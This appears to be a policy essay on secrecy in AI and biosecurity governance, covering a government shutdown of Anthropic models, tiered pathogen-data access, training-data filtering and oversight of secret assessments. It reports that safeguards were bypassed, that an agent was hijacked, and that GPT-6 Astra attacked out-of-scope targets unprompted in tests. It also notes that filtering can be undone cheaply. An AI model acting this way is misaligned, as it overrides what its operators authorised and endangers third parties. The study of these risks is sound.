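CAISI kept testing in private. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, though the results apparently had little influence on that decision. CAISI later tested the repaired safeguards, but the public learned of its favourable verdict only from Anthropic itself. Britain's AI Security Institute was more visible. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's two models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

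By 8 November the centre, now called CAISSI, had still not resumed its public reports and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the administration or the industry. Without published reports, outsiders would find it hard to notice if officials did this.

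### The case for secrecy

The government has a good reason to hide the test itself. Suppose the NSA gives a model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 60. If the developer can read the tasks, it can train the model to refuse or fail them. The model might then complete only 5 of those tasks, but 58 of another 100 it had never seen. Its score would make it look much safer, although it would be almost as dangerous as before.

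Attackers could learn from the test too. Some tasks might use real flaws that nobody has repaired, and the choice of tasks might show which methods the NSA knows how to detect. If the list of trusted partners were public, thieves would also know which companies have early access to a powerful hacking tool. The reviews are voluntary, so companies that have handed over confidential customer lists might stop cooperating if officials published those lists.

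The government also had a case for acting quickly and saying little in public on 12 June. Describing the technique publicly would have let people try it on Fable 5 before Anthropic could block it. Nobody could have undone a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid, whereas the government could lift the shutdown if it proved unnecessary, and it did lift it 18 days later.

These arguments make a strong case for hiding the tasks and any weakness that the company has not yet fixed, but a weaker one for hiding the framework. Schools hide exam questions but tell pupils what the exam covers and what they need to pass. Similarly, Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay secret, but argues that there is no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or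 the criteria for judging one.

Publishing the threshold would carry some risk, since a developer could aim to finish just below it. The seven pages may also contain more sensitive detail than the leaks suggest. But the government says it cannot separate out and release any part of them. That is hard to believe of a document that tells companies how to take part in a voluntary scheme, especially since the order already outlines it.

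### What the secrecy cost

The US government protected very little by withholding details from Anthropic on 12 June. Only Anthropic could repair the fault, and by that evening it had read what it believed was the report behind the order. It then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. A clear written description from the government might have let Anthropic start sooner.

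Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its models down, according to the source at the company, whereas Project Zero normally gives software companies 90 days to repair a flaw. The comparison is a little unfair, because a software company can't recall every copy of its program, while Anthropic could switch its models off within hours. But the order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence, and the first of them regained access two weeks later.

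The secrecy harmed outsiders more than it harmed Anthropic. They could not check whether the weakness justified an order that affected, by the company's count, hundreds of millions of people. Once the new filter was working, CAISI could have reported, without describing the technique, which other models had produced the same results. That would have shown how large the danger was and tested Anthropic's main claim. Instead, the public had to rely on a company defending its product, anonymous officials defending their decision and one expert the company had chosen.

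Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government treats rival companies alike. Officials said other companies' models were below the bar set by Mythos but did not say where the bar was. Two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which may mean the model had reached the bar or officials had become more cautious. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military use of its models. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the June order, but a published threshold would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

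Smaller companies may also know too little about the reviews to volunteer for them. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported this fear about companies outside the August briefing. The government would then see fewer models before their release. The senators also warned that customers who think American models may suddenly become unavailable could switch to Chinese ones, which the US government cannot test before release or order anyone to withdraw.

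## Should AI models and biological data themselves be restricted?

The June 2026 order took away Anthropic's models but left every published account of them in circulation. Restricting a capability differs from restricting a report about it, mainly because a capable model can supply information that a report leaves out.

Suppose a scientist leaves two steps of a dangerous method out of a paper, and an untrained reader has a 5 per cent chance of working out each one. The reader then has a 0.25 per cent chance of working out both. If an AI model raises each chance to 50 per cent, the chance of working out both rises to 25 per cent, a hundred times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why withholding information from papers achieves less as models improve, and why it matters more who can use the models.

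A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, refuse some users or switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights. Biological data falls somewhere in between, since people can either read it or train a model on it.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Law professor Doni Bloomfield and colleagues would control some of the biological data because the models are hard to control. Bloomfield explains in Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons* that building specialised biological models is becoming fairly cheap and widespread. Producing the data still takes a laboratory and trained staff. The models will probably also keep needing large datasets, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

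The proposal grades data by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | An account, with a record of who downloads what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Proof of identity |
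| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat | Approval of each use, inside a secure computer system |
| 4 | How to make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening beforehand, with the tightest security |

The proposal would leave almost all biological data at level 0. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote it, called 99 per cent "a pretty good guess" in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, but said there were no numbers behind it. She thought the top two levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer. She said the number could be higher, because nobody has a clear view of what private companies are producing.

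At the top levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. Their code would run where the data is stored, and they would receive only checked results. Britain's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records that, according to Pannu, cover 95 per cent of the population. For pathogen data, the system would also have to stop scientists from taking away models they had trained there, since a model could pose much of the same danger as the data. Training large models inside such a system takes far more computing power than analysing health records, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

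An independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would write the rules. A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification within a fixed time. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Universities or other vetted institutions could host the data and admit researchers under government standards. Anyone refused access could appeal to a neutral body.

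The rules would apply to every scientist, while the US policy of July 2026 covers mainly federally funded work. They would not restrict existing data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, argues that removing public data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health. She adds that most of the data needed for future models doesn't exist yet.

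### Why a 2004 committee chose openness

A committee of scientists considered a similar question twenty years earlier and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) advised the US government to keep the genomes of dangerous microbes freely available. The committee argued that openness had served science well, most recently during the SARS outbreak of 2003. It also thought that restriction wouldn't work, because a genome fits in a file of a few megabytes and foreign databases would hold copies. It added that a genome gave little help to anyone without advanced skills, and that an attacker could also use genes from harmless organisms.

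The committee rejected the idea of asking users to register with a name, address and institution, although many people at its workshop had liked it at first. A determined attacker could get the data elsewhere, and honest scientists feared that rivals would learn what they were working on.

AI has weakened the argument about skill the most, because an amateur who could learn little from a genome in 2004 may learn more from it with a capable model. The argument about foreign copies is as strong as ever for old data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme needs other countries to adopt similar rules. The two proposals also overlap less than they seem to, since the committee was writing mainly about genome sequences, while levels 3 and 4 mostly cover laboratory measurements that link a change in a virus to its effect. They conflict mainly at level 1, where users would need an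 account to read new sequences of many ordinary viruses, a requirement very close to the registration scheme the committee rejected.

The 2004 committee also asked scientists and security experts to meet regularly in case new advances justified restrictions. So its members might not object to a narrow rule today, although they would probably want evidence that it would protect people.

Such a rule would be hardest to apply during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine makers were using early laboratory data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of that data could have fallen into level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 a board would have had to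 decide that the outbreak was serious before anybody knew its size. It would be safer to lift the controls automatically when health authorities report an unexplained cluster of cases, and let the board restore them later.

### Does leaving data out of training work?

Some developers already leave data on dangerous viruses out of training. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA from across the living world but left out viruses that infect complex organisms, including people. Pannu, who took part in that work, says the model then performed close to randomly on tasks involving those viruses. But nobody trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on the full data, so it's hard to tell how much of the poor performance came from the exclusion.

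Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. In one test, the models had to predict how a mutation would affect a protein.

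Larger models normally do better at this. The filtered models gained 99 per cent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral proteins. There were so few viral tests that the true figure for viral proteins could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and for some others the filter made hardly any difference.

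The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the proteins they had removed. The models regained almost all of their performance on the two tasks tested, and the computing time cost about $80 at most. That figure doesn't account for the skill required, and the tests don't measure whether anyone could design or make a dangerous virus.

The protection from leaving out data seems to last longer in ordinary language models, but not long enough to stop a determined person. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on that subject but no worse on others. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that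 undoing the filtering would still cost less than $100 for someone with a suitable dataset. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone included it in the question or let them search for it.

These results make a fairly good case for controlling data as well as filtering it, since a filter does little when anyone can download what the developer left out. Pannu makes this point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) and adds that developers have no expert guidance on which data to exclude, so they guess. However, the protein experiment used sequences that are already public, which the proposed controls wouldn't cover. The case for these controls therefore depends on future laboratory data adding a lot of dangerous ability that existing sequences can't. Bloomfield and colleagues say this assumption still needs testing, and mention that some models already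 predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive.

Filtering training data also hinders defenders. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes a workshop where Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said that the company had left millions of viral sequences out of the data for its ESM3 protein model, making it less useful to researchers who study viruses or develop vaccines. Another speaker, Anthony Gitter, noted that older tools that don't use AI can still match AI models on some tasks, such as predicting how a virus will behave. For those tasks, filtering may hinder vaccine researchers without doing much to stop an attacker.

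### Three ways to release a model

Developers can also control who uses a finished model.

| | Open weights | General access with safeguards | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with suitable hardware | Any customer | Approved people or organisations |
| What the developer can do about misuse | Almost nothing after release | Block requests and close accounts | The same, and refuse entry |
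| What independent researchers can study | The whole model | Its answers, within the safeguards | Whatever the developer lets them see |
| Main weakness | Users can remove the safeguards | Users may find a way round them | The gatekeeper may choose badly or unfairly |

Most specialised biological models have open weights. In January 2026 NTI suggested matching access to risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises the proposal's four levels. Harmless tools would need no checks, while the riskiest would be limited to documented projects with institutional oversight. *Know your scientist* borrows from the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists, software would screen the model's output, and the provider would look for worrying patterns of use over time. According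 to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users who want their more advanced capabilities.

Vetted access has gone furthest in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million for open-source security groups. The partners could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, which corresponds to the case in the expected-loss comparison where only defenders learn the method.

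OpenAI instead restricted access to some of a model's abilities. On 1 September 2026 it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber danger in its own safety rules, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

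OpenAI's arrangement lets far more people benefit from the model's other capabilities, but it relies on filters to recognise dangerous requests. Amazon's researchers got round Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 within days of its release. Under Glasswing, outsiders had no access to the model and so could not try to get round its filters, though a thief could still have stolen an approved user's login.

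Vetting users also does little about a model that causes harm by itself, because this can happen even when the user is honest. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with the cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent.

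### How much time does a restriction buy?

Vetted access protects people only until somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Maiwald and colleagues, writing in October 2026, expect open models to spread dangerous capabilities "a few months" after the leading models come out. Closed models are still clearly ahead in general ability. In late September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave the best closed model 58 points on its index, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own open model, which it said was ahead of its open rivals. The points don't translate directly into months, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill may be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability.

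If the gap is six months, restricting a cyber model could be very useful, because software makers could repair many of the worst flaws in that time, provided their customers install the updates. The same gap would help much less against a new virus. Researchers designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of receiving the genome, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took far longer.

Because new models keep arriving, vetted access can give defenders the same head start with every generation, but they have to use it each time. Keeping a model off the market for six months while nobody repairs anything delays the harm by six months and prevents very little of it.

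### What uplift trials found

How much harm a restriction can prevent also depends on how much the models help attackers. Researchers have tested this on computers and in a laboratory, and the two kinds of test gave very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared beginners who could use language models with beginners who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with models were about four times as accurate. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so more practised users might have gained more. About nine in ten participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

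Active Site's laboratory trial found much less. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use language models. Both tried a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of engineering a virus.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
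|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the task with the most notable difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the series, so the first row is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

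Both studies can be right, because a model can explain a technique very well to someone who still lacks the practical skill that Vogel described. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, which later ones have far surpassed, and by early October 2026 nobody seemed to have published a similar trial with newer models. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI and bioengineering, argues that design tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses but cannot yet invent a new virus from nothing. The trial cannot settle whether that is right, because its participants were beginners.

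### The case against restriction

The weak laboratory result is one of the main reasons to oppose restrictions. If models barely help beginners, a government that limits them gives up definite benefits to prevent an uncertain harm. Restrictions may also do little to stop the most capable attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, says that access controls might stop individuals with few resources but perhaps not states or other well-equipped groups.

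Supporters of restriction reply that they mainly hope to stop individuals with few resources. Pannu thinks a state has little reason to release a pandemic virus that would infect its own population. There is some evidence that dangerous people use these tools. The Irish Times reports a Cambridge study of Boko Haram militants who used several chatbots, including for help with explosives. War on the Rocks mentions five cases Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. But explosives are much easier to make than viruses, and someone may hide their country simply because the company doesn't serve it. These cases are a better reason to watch for misuse than to close a whole class of models.

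Restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues learned how durable their safeguard was by attacking it, which required full control of the model. Someone who can only type questions into a company's website can't do that. They released their models so that others could study them too. Closed data causes a similar problem. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model has learned from such data. Giving vetted researchers deeper access would solve these problems only if someone other than the developer chose them, because companies could otherwise choose their own critics.

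Many defenders may be unable to get access. Glasswing's best-known partners were large and mostly American. Katie Moussouris or a university virologist can probably get approval, but an unknown researcher in Kinshasa may not know whom to ask. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no institution to vouch for them, and neither may a hospital laboratory in a poor country, where a new disease may appear first.

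Access through a developer's website could help some of these people, because they wouldn't need expensive computers of their own. Speakers at the National Academies' workshop also called for fair access and for giving scientists with fewer resources a part in writing the rules. So far the clearest commitments have gone to a rich country. A British government text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* announces an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, including trusted access to their models. A similar promise to public health laboratories in Africa or South Asia would answer the objection more convincingly.

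Academic incentives may also limit managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion committees, says that universities reward scientists for publishing open code and weights, and that most wouldn't give the same credit for a controlled release. A controlled release also costs money for as long as people use the tool. Funders could cover that cost, but academics seeking promotion would still have a reason to publish everything.

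The objection about power is perhaps the strongest, because it would hold even if the danger were real and the controls worked. Whoever controls access to a powerful model also decides which companies can repair their products first and which scientists can compete. With open weights, no one has that power. Even well-meaning gatekeepers can become too cautious. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, told the workshop that when a paper on weaknesses in DNA screening was reviewed, the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing material until everyone was satisfied. The eleven laboratories had the same problem when each could veto publication.

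Bloomfield and colleagues take this objection seriously. They describe how committees at the National Institutes of Health sometimes took months over requests for human genetic data, and how scientists complained of arbitrary decisions they had little way to appeal. The proposed board would have clear written rules, deadlines and appeals to prevent these problems. Users seeking access to AI models have no comparable protections. A company can refuse a user without giving reasons, and in the summer of 2026 the US government approved some users under a framework it wouldn't publish.

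Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so developers have good reason to limit access to the most capable models to vetted users at first, even when the evidence of risk is weak. But a temporary restriction can easily become permanent if whoever controls access profits from it, so it should have an end date, and extending it should require new evidence.

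## How can the public check an assessment it may not read?

Anyone who extends a restriction should have to produce evidence for it, but the evidence is often what they are withholding, so someone has to check it on the public's behalf. Political theorists have argued about this problem for decades, mostly in the context of espionage and war, and much of the argument also applies to biology and AI.

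### Can citizens agree to a secret?

Governments usually defend secrets as necessary. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the example of the British government, which refused to disclose the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq. The government said that Cabinet government could not work properly without such secrecy. That may be true, but the government was judging whether its own secrecy was necessary.

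The American political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts necessity as one justification for secrecy and adds another, which *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* calls "second order publicity about first order secrecy". This means that a government may keep something secret if it is open about doing so and about why. Thompson and Amy Gutmann turned this into a rule that officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens judge the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

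Under this rule, a legislature could approve secret tests of AI models and set a date for publishing old results without seeing the test questions. The unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models would not meet the rule, because it is the policy that citizens are supposed to judge.

In 2007 Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, replied that the rule still leaves officials in charge, because only they can work out how much harm a disclosure would do. He compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even giving reasons can be risky, since an agency that announces a secret assessment of a small extremist group tells the group that somebody is watching it. So officials also decide how much explanation is safe, and citizens who press them may get only very general reasons.

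Sagar's main example was the US intelligence budget. For half a century officials had resisted publishing even the total, and a former CIA director told Congress that releasing one figure would soon lead to questions about the details. But a 2007 law required the government to publish the total. It has done so every year since and still publishes few details. This supports Sagar's suspicion that officials exaggerate the harm of disclosure, but it also shows that a legislature can overrule them.

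Sagar also answers the objection that citizens need very little information to judge a policy. He says the right amount depends on the case, so nobody can fix it in advance. He adds that the executive can lawfully withhold the information, whatever the amount. His answer is a fair warning against treating the five levels of detail as a formula. For example, if people doubt that officials measured the size of a danger correctly, publishing only the size won't settle the dispute.

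His most serious claim is that citizens have no good reason to trust overseers who work in secret, because they can't tell when the overseers have done well. This problem is worse for spying than for science, because a report about a terrorist group may rest on one informer whom nobody else can question, while a second laboratory can repeat a test of a chatbot. The public then needs to know what the second laboratory found, whether it had full access and whether it was free to disagree.

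### Legislators and judges who can see secrets

Many countries give a few legislators access to secrets so that they can question the agencies on behalf of voters. But the agencies control what these legislators see. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned from the news that President Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants. Sagar expects agencies to withhold information most often from committees with many critics of the government, which are the ones most likely to object.

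The members also can't speak freely, because they have to decide by majority what to disclose if they are to avoid the unilateralist's curse. A majority from the president's party may protect the president, and a majority from the other party may reveal something embarrassing but necessary. One partial remedy would be to let the minority publish that it objected, and how often it has objected, without naming the subject.

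Sagar considers whether better access would be enough. Legislatures and courts in Germany, Norway and Canada see more than their American counterparts. But a 2006 Council of Europe report found that some European states had knowingly helped the United States with secret and unlawful detentions, and that others had ignored them.

American courts may examine a classified record for themselves when somebody sues for it, but they have usually deferred to the agency's prediction of harm. Sagar cites a review of hundreds of such cases since 1974, in which the courts nearly always let the government withhold the record. In practice, judges check whether officials followed the right steps. That can help when officials have skipped one, but it rarely tests whether releasing the record would be dangerous.

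### Mixed panels

A panel of scientists and officials has the expertise that judges lack, but it can fail because nobody consults it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) cites this criticism of the NSABB. The board was meant to be on call to help with difficult experiments, but the government rarely asked it to, and the board has not offered this kind of support since the bird flu dispute of 2012.

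The same critics, Snyder and colleagues, want an independent authority that would give routine technical advice, let scientists report mistakes without punishment, and impose increasing penalties on people who keep breaking the rules. It would hear about more cases because scientists would have a reason to approach it. It should also be able to open cases itself, because otherwise it would see only those that people chose to refer.

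### Summaries at a lower classification

An agency can publish a secret report with the sensitive parts removed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, did this with a report on covert tests of airport security. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*, the public version disclosed that a process set up in 2015 to deal with security weaknesses had not yet resolved any it had identified. Passengers could learn that the airport security agency was failing to fix known weaknesses without learning how to get a weapon past security.

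A summary can also mislead, because its writers choose what to leave out. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version of the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq omitted caveats and dissents in the secret version. Someone who has read both versions should therefore confirm in writing that the summary expresses as much uncertainty as the original. The summary should also give any dissenting agency a sentence of its own.

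Sometimes officials publish no summary at all. In October 2024 about 40 researchers tested several AI systems at an event run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the organisers completed a report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites several people familiar with the matter, who said the institute withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, which would be a political reason rather than a security one. The institute declined to comment.

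### Expiry dates

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that the harm from publishing a state secret would eventually end, while the public would always benefit from being able to judge its officials. That suggests putting an end date on secrets. But he admitted that a limit was hard to set in defence and foreign affairs.

Sagar adds that later governments may have their own reasons to keep old secrets. In 2001, shortly before the archives were due to open Ronald Reagan's papers, President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Historians expected Reagan's papers to cover the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal involving Bush's father. President Obama revoked the order in 2009. Officials can also destroy evidence, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair.

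A dangerous biological method may never become safe to publish, so setting a date to review the decision to restrict it works better than setting a date to publish it. The restriction would lapse on the review date unless people who had not made the original decision renewed it and gave their reasons. For the most dangerous material, a lapse could mean giving access to additional vetted researchers instead of publishing everything.

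Even if an agency never publishes its old assessments, it could also help people judge its reliability by scoring its past forecasts, as Mandel and Barnes did for Canadian analysts, and publishing the results every year. That would give citizens some of the evidence for trust that Sagar says they lack. The scores would reveal little about how well the agency forecasts rare disasters, since almost none of those forecasts come due.

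### Whistleblowers

Sagar thinks democracies depend on leaks to discover abuses of secrecy, as with the wiretapping. This makes him uneasy, because the system then relies on newspapers and the good character of individuals. A leaker also decides alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies.

Protected reporting channels are supposed to give such people an alternative. An employee of a US intelligence agency can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who judges whether it is credible. The head of the agency must then send it to Congress within seven days. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence missed the deadline for forwarding it, and Congress received it after a public dispute.

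California's AI law protects employees who assess or manage serious risks at the companies it covers. They can report a specific and substantial danger to officials or to people with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't offer the same protection for going to a newspaper. If an engineer learned of a danger from classified intelligence, the state officials receiving the report might not have clearance to hear about it.

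### Evaluators inside AI companies

A company can let outside experts work with its models and staff, so that they see evidence a system card leaves out. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an early version of this. A CAISI team had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two new security flaws. The team first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

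The experts had found something useful, but OpenAI, not the experts, decided to tell the public about it. Outside checkers who need a company's permission to publish are better able to protect its customers than to inform them.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside the leading AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, but no court can enforce it.

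The value of such promises depends on their terms. An evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss has reasons to soften its criticism. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may miss what an earlier version did during training, as outsiders missed the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal. The contract should let evaluators choose what to inspect and publish a short conclusion that the company can check for secrets but not rewrite. An evaluator publishing a finding that delays a profitable launch would be good evidence that the pledges have had an effect.

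### A review procedure for AI safety research

Navaie sets out the most complete recent procedure for deciding what researchers may withhold. When somebody wants to restrict part of a study, a committee meets that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge is proprietary, an AI company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert. But if the study claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, the committee must still include a named external reviewer. Claims that people will use to justify releasing a model or making policy must be reviewed by a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

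The committee has to complete and sign a record with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible that is, and how much harm it would cause.
3. Whether removing passages, combining data or limiting access would reduce the danger.
4. How much the researchers will disclose, and to whom.
5. The date or event that will trigger a new decision.

A missing part of the record is a reason to reject the restriction. The public sees a shorter log entry that lists the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date of the next review and the names of the committee members who signed. For the most consequential claims, the chair also attests that the committee completed the record in good faith.

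Anyone can appeal a restriction through a public channel for corrections. They can argue that the restriction is too broad, poorly justified or past its review date, or that the committee wasn't independent enough. A second committee then decides, and at least half its members must be new.

This satisfies most of Thompson's test, because outsiders know that a secret exists and can challenge it. It also answers part of Sagar's objection, since named people have to give reasons before they know who might ask for them. But the lead researcher helps judge a restriction that may protect their own work from criticism. Up to half of the appeal committee may have made the original decision, which seems too many. Outsiders have grounds for an appeal once the review date passes, but the restriction doesn't end then, so it could last indefinitely if nobody notices it.

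People who appeal can't read the material either. Someone who suspects a chatbot test was badly designed can say so, but only the committee can examine the material. Navaie partly addresses this by proposing spot audits and a lottery that would send some studies to independent testers. The lottery wouldn't depend on an outsider guessing where the errors are.

There is some evidence that AI safety research needs outside checks. In a pilot study, Navaie examined 10 papers on making AI systems safe. Nine discussed their limitations substantially, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it. Even so, the confidence interval for the share of papers citing any such check extends only to 28 per cent.

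### RAND's framework for biosecurity

Atanda and colleagues at RAND begin much earlier. While writing a proposal, a lead researcher fills in a short form, usually in less than half an hour. If managers approve the project, the researcher completes a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. The researcher repeats both forms at the end, in case the project has produced something unexpected.

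The longer form has two five-point scales, one for how likely misuse is and one for how serious it would be. The two scores place the project on a grid of 25 squares, divided into four groups from no risk to critical, although one passage names only three. Most projects should pass quickly. Riskier ones may continue with limits on publishing methods or data, and in rare cases managers may stop the work.

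| | Navaie | Atanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Research on AI safety | Biosecurity research at RAND, though others can adapt it |
| Starts when | Somebody wants to withhold material | Researchers are preparing a proposal |
| Who judges | The lead researcher, an unconnected reviewer and an outside expert | The lead researcher, then managers, with an independent review body where needed |
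| How they judge | A signed record with five parts | Written answers, plus scores for likelihood and impact |
| Next review | On a date or event in the record | During the project and at its end |

Starting early, as RAND's approach does, would have helped with bird flu. But the mousepox researchers didn't know who had smallpox, so they could only have guessed at a likelihood score. Expressing such a guess as a number may make it look more reliable than it is. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short. They tested it on invented scenarios and some of RAND's own projects, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

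The two procedures would work well together. Researchers could use RAND's forms to spot a problem early, and Navaie's committee could take over once they wanted to withhold something.

### Protein designs held by a third party

Companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for sequences that could produce something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could defeat those checks. Working only on computers, they used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. The screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

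Other scientists needed the data to check these results, but an attacker could have used the same data to look for sequences that still got through. The team gave the data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. The material is sorted into several tiers by how dangerous it is. There are also plans to release it once the danger has passed and to hand it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

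This avoids the main problem in the botulinum case, where the team that made the claim also controlled the sequence needed to test it. But the separation isn't complete, because Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, gave IBBIS money to look after the data, and one of the study's authors works at IBBIS. IBBIS could reassure outsiders by publishing how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long applicants wait.

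### An audit of four chatbots

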